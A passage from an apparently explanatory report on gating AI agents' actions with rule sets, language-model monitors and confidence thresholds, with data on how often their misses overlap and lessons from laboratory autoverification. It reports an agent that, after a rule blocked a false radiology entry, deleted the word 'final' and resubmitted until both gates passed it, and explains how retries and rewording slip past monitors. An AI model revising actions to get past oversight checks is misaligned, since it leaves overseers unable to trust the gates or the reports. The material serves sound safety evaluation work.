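|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% | 0 | – |
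| Rules | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 196 | 36% |
| Rules and monitor | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the rules and the monitor reduced the error rate by about a third (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5 percentage points). The effect of the rules alone is less certain, with an interval from a 6.1-point fall to a 0.5-point rise. The error rate depended more on the agent than on the gate. With permissions only, it ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

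Individual cases show what each gate could detect. GLM-5.3 tried to add a finding from the previous day's X-ray to its summary of a CT scan, and a rule blocked the entry because the source belonged to another examination. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recorded the investigation of a growing lung nodule as complete. After a first block, it corrected its citations and the new version passed the rules, but the monitor blocked it because the latest report recommended a biopsy.

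Both gates missed some errors in which a document appeared to support the agent. In one scenario, a family doctor's letter said that, according to the patient, an MRI done elsewhere was unremarkable, but no report was available. Three of the six agents ended with a high-severity error even with both gates running. Using a more capable monitor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents didn't help. The error rate was 18.2%, compared with 16.1% with Gemma, a difference well within chance.

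About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. The unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. They would be a bigger problem at a hospital that sent every held entry to a person, because staff would have to review each one. The full configuration made 595 blocks in 546 attempts, which would have meant more than one review per attempt on average.

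The study doesn't show how much the two gates' misses overlap, because the researchers never ran the monitor without the rules. Comparing individual attempts wouldn't establish the overlap either, since an agent's result can change between runs under the same conditions. When the researchers repeated the runs for two agents, the results matched in about 88% of attempts.

### One stream of actions, three gates

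Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and falsely holds 0.4% of sound ones, the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March. The rates for the other two gates are invented. The rule set misses 30% of harmful actions and falsely holds 2% of sound ones, while the confidence threshold misses 50% and falsely holds 10%.

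| Gate | Harmful actions released | Harmful actions held | Sound actions held | Share of holds that are harmful | Review time at 5 minutes per hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Monitor | 3.4 | 16.6 | 40 | 29% | 5 hours |
| Rule set | 6 | 14 | 200 | 7% | 18 hours |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 | 998 | 1% | 84 hours |

The monitor holds about 57 actions, of which about 17 are harmful. As with delta checks, most holds are false alarms because harmful actions are rare. Because the monitor's miss rate is uncertain, it might release anywhere from about 2 to 6 harmful actions.

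The ranking depends on the assumed rates. Rules written for a narrow task could do much better than assumed here, while the rates assumed for the threshold are already generous. If the confidence scores of harmful and sound actions each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the score needs an AUROC of about 0.82 for the threshold to catch half the harmful actions at this false-hold rate. The best AUROC in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment was 0.64, at which the threshold would catch only about 4 of the 20 harmful actions.

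### What a second gate adds

Suppose an action must pass both the monitor and the rule set. If their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.17 × 0.30, or 5.1%, so about one harmful action gets through instead of 3.4. If the rules also miss everything the monitor misses, 3.4 still get through. Either way, the number of sound actions held rises from 40 to at least 200.

Yang measured how much such misses overlap, using 1,119 labelled actions, of which the gates should have stopped 560. The rule set contained 174 text patterns, and the monitors were four language models.

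| Pair of gates | Miss rates separately | Expected joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a monitor | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two monitors | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the monitor missed almost exactly as few actions together as independence predicts, while the two monitors missed nearly five times as many. Yang expresses this overlap as an equivalent number of independent gates, n:

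joint miss rate = gⁿ, where g is the geometric mean of the gates' separate miss rates

Two gates with independent misses have n = 2. If they have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same actions, n = 1. Yang's pairs of monitors scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and the pairs of rules and a monitor between 1.80 and 2.13. Applying those ranges to the stream of 10,000 actions gives these results:

| Added to the first monitor | Harmful actions released if misses are independent | Harmful actions released with Yang's overlap | Sound actions held |
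|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 3.4 | 40 |
| The rule set | 1.0 | 0.8–1.4 | 200–240 |
| Another monitor with the same error rates | 0.6 | 1.2–2.3 | 40–80 |

Adding the rules probably stops more harmful actions than adding a second monitor, even though the rules miss more on their own. But the rules also hold at least 120 more sound actions for review. That is worthwhile for large payments, but a second monitor may be better for small, reversible actions.

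A gate's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three monitors had missed.

Monitors' misses may coincide because some actions are hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) recommends giving monitors independent records to check and including a rule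 engine among the monitors.

A threshold on the agent's own confidence score is likely to let through some of its mistakes, because the misunderstanding that causes a wrong action can also raise the score. In the radiology study, 58% of the false statements in the misleading versions cited the misleading document. An agent that relies on a document enough to cite it may well give its answer a high score.

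Yang's results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the gates. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in an unfamiliar set about cloud services, databases and similar systems. On that set, the rules' misses also overlapped more with the monitors' misses. An organisation should therefore measure the overlap on its own agents' actions before relying on a second gate.

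### From laboratories to agents

Laboratories have released results without review for decades, which suggests that people could do the same with agents' outputs. The comparison depends on four premises:

1. Outputs are of a few, well-defined kinds.
2. A doubtful output can be measured again.
3. Errors do not depend on the gate.
4. Past outputs are a fair guide to later ones.

All four are largely true of a potassium test. Each is true of some agent tasks and false of others.

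### Few, well-defined kinds of output

Lotz and Wenzel argue that a laboratory can validate an analyser because its task is fixed, while a research agent gets a different task each time. Validating each tool separately doesn't solve this, because nobody has validated the agent's choice of which tools to combine.

The premise holds for agents with a narrow job, such as issuing refunds or changing bookings. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Only 15% stated requirements precise enough to verify, and all of those were for agents with a specific job. In three such benchmarks, rules could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. For example, one airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the prohibition was only in its prompt.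 Checking the flight's status before each cancellation would prevent this.

A general coding agent can run any command, so its actions can't all be sorted into known kinds. But a gate arguably only needs to classify the actions that affect something outside the agent's workspace. The agent can work freely in an isolated copy of the project, while the gate checks a few types of action, such as publishing code, sending data and changing a production system. Anything that doesn't fit a known kind stays on hold.

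Holding every unfamiliar kind of action limits accidents while the agent works, but it doesn't make the finished work easier to judge. A pull request is a well-defined kind of action, yet its code may contain a security flaw that no rule describes. Holding everything unfamiliar also blocks some outputs unnecessarily. In the radiology study, the rule that rejected any status claim without a defined check caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks in the rules-only configuration.

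### Measuring a doubtful output again

A lab technologist who doubts a potassium result can rerun the same tube or ask for a new sample. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to generate the output again and compare the results. This works for answers, drafts and code because the agent can redo them before they take effect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tests agents that use a confidence signal to decide when to retry, and finds that resampling and voting alone can provide most of the improvement.

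In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested voting on a larger scale. They had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single version to 131 for a group of three that followed the majority. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

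Voting is much less useful if the agents share a misunderstanding. With permissions only, all six agents made a high-severity error in three of the 48 radiology scenarios. Repeating a laboratory test has the same weakness, so Mayo checked suspect chloride readings on a different analyser.

An agent's operator can check a source other than the model. If it's unclear whether a parcel was returned, the carrier's scan is better evidence than five more answers from the same model. If it's unclear what the user wanted, the operator can ask the user. Generating another output can't undo an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment.

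### Errors that depend on the gate

Unlike an analyser, an agent may change its output in response to a block. In the radiology study, gates made at least one justified block in each of 170 attempts, and 41 of those attempts (24%) still ended with a high-severity error. In one, an agent recorded a blood clot in the lung as "definitely absent" in a final report, citing an older scan from another hospital. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent removed the word "final" and resubmitted the rest, and both gates let the revised entry through.

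Retries can also make a gate's miss rate understate the risk. If a monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that kept trying a harmful action would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). An identical retry would probably get the same verdict, so the risk depends on how much the agent changes the action between attempts.

The premise holds best when any action the gate stops goes to a person, the agent can't try again, and nobody gains by getting a bad action past the gate. A nightly job that corrects the format of addresses might meet these conditions. An agent that reads customers' messages doesn't, because a customer can reword a request until it passes. The premise also fails if a developer trains the agent on the gate's decisions, because the training then rewards whatever passes, including errors the gate can't detect.

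The operator can restore much of the premise with a repeat rule like the one in Çinpolat's laboratory. If the radiology system had sent every retry after a block to a person, that person would have seen all 41 attempts in which an error survived a justified block. The rule would also mean more reviews, because people would see the cases behind unnecessary blocks too. And the rule doesn't stop someone who gets a harmful action through on the first try.

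### Past outputs as a guide

If the shop's refund agent keeps the same model, tools and policy, last month's error rate is a reasonable guide to this month's. Past error rates are a much less reliable guide for rare actions, new kinds of request and agents whose model changes often.

After a model change, an agent's old record can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. When Hong, She and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on one benchmark, the share of runs that broke a requirement fell from 52% to 20%. The gate's record may not carry over either. With the same 11 radiology rules, 73% of blocks were justified when the agent was Gemma-4-31B, but only 11% when it was Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rules blocked Claude unnecessarily 31 times and left its error rate unchanged at 7.3%.

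However, laboratories don't rely on past results alone. They also run control samples and retest after changes, and an agent's operator can do the same with planted test cases. This reply is strong because it relies on current tests and doesn't assume the agent will behave as it did before.

But a planted case reveals less about an agent than a control sample does about an analyser. The analyser measures the control the same way it measures every patient's potassium, so one bad control result can reveal a problem with all the patients' results. A planted refund request tests the agent on one message and one set of records, and the agent may handle the next customer's wording differently. The shop would therefore need many varied planted cases, as well as its random checks of real refunds.
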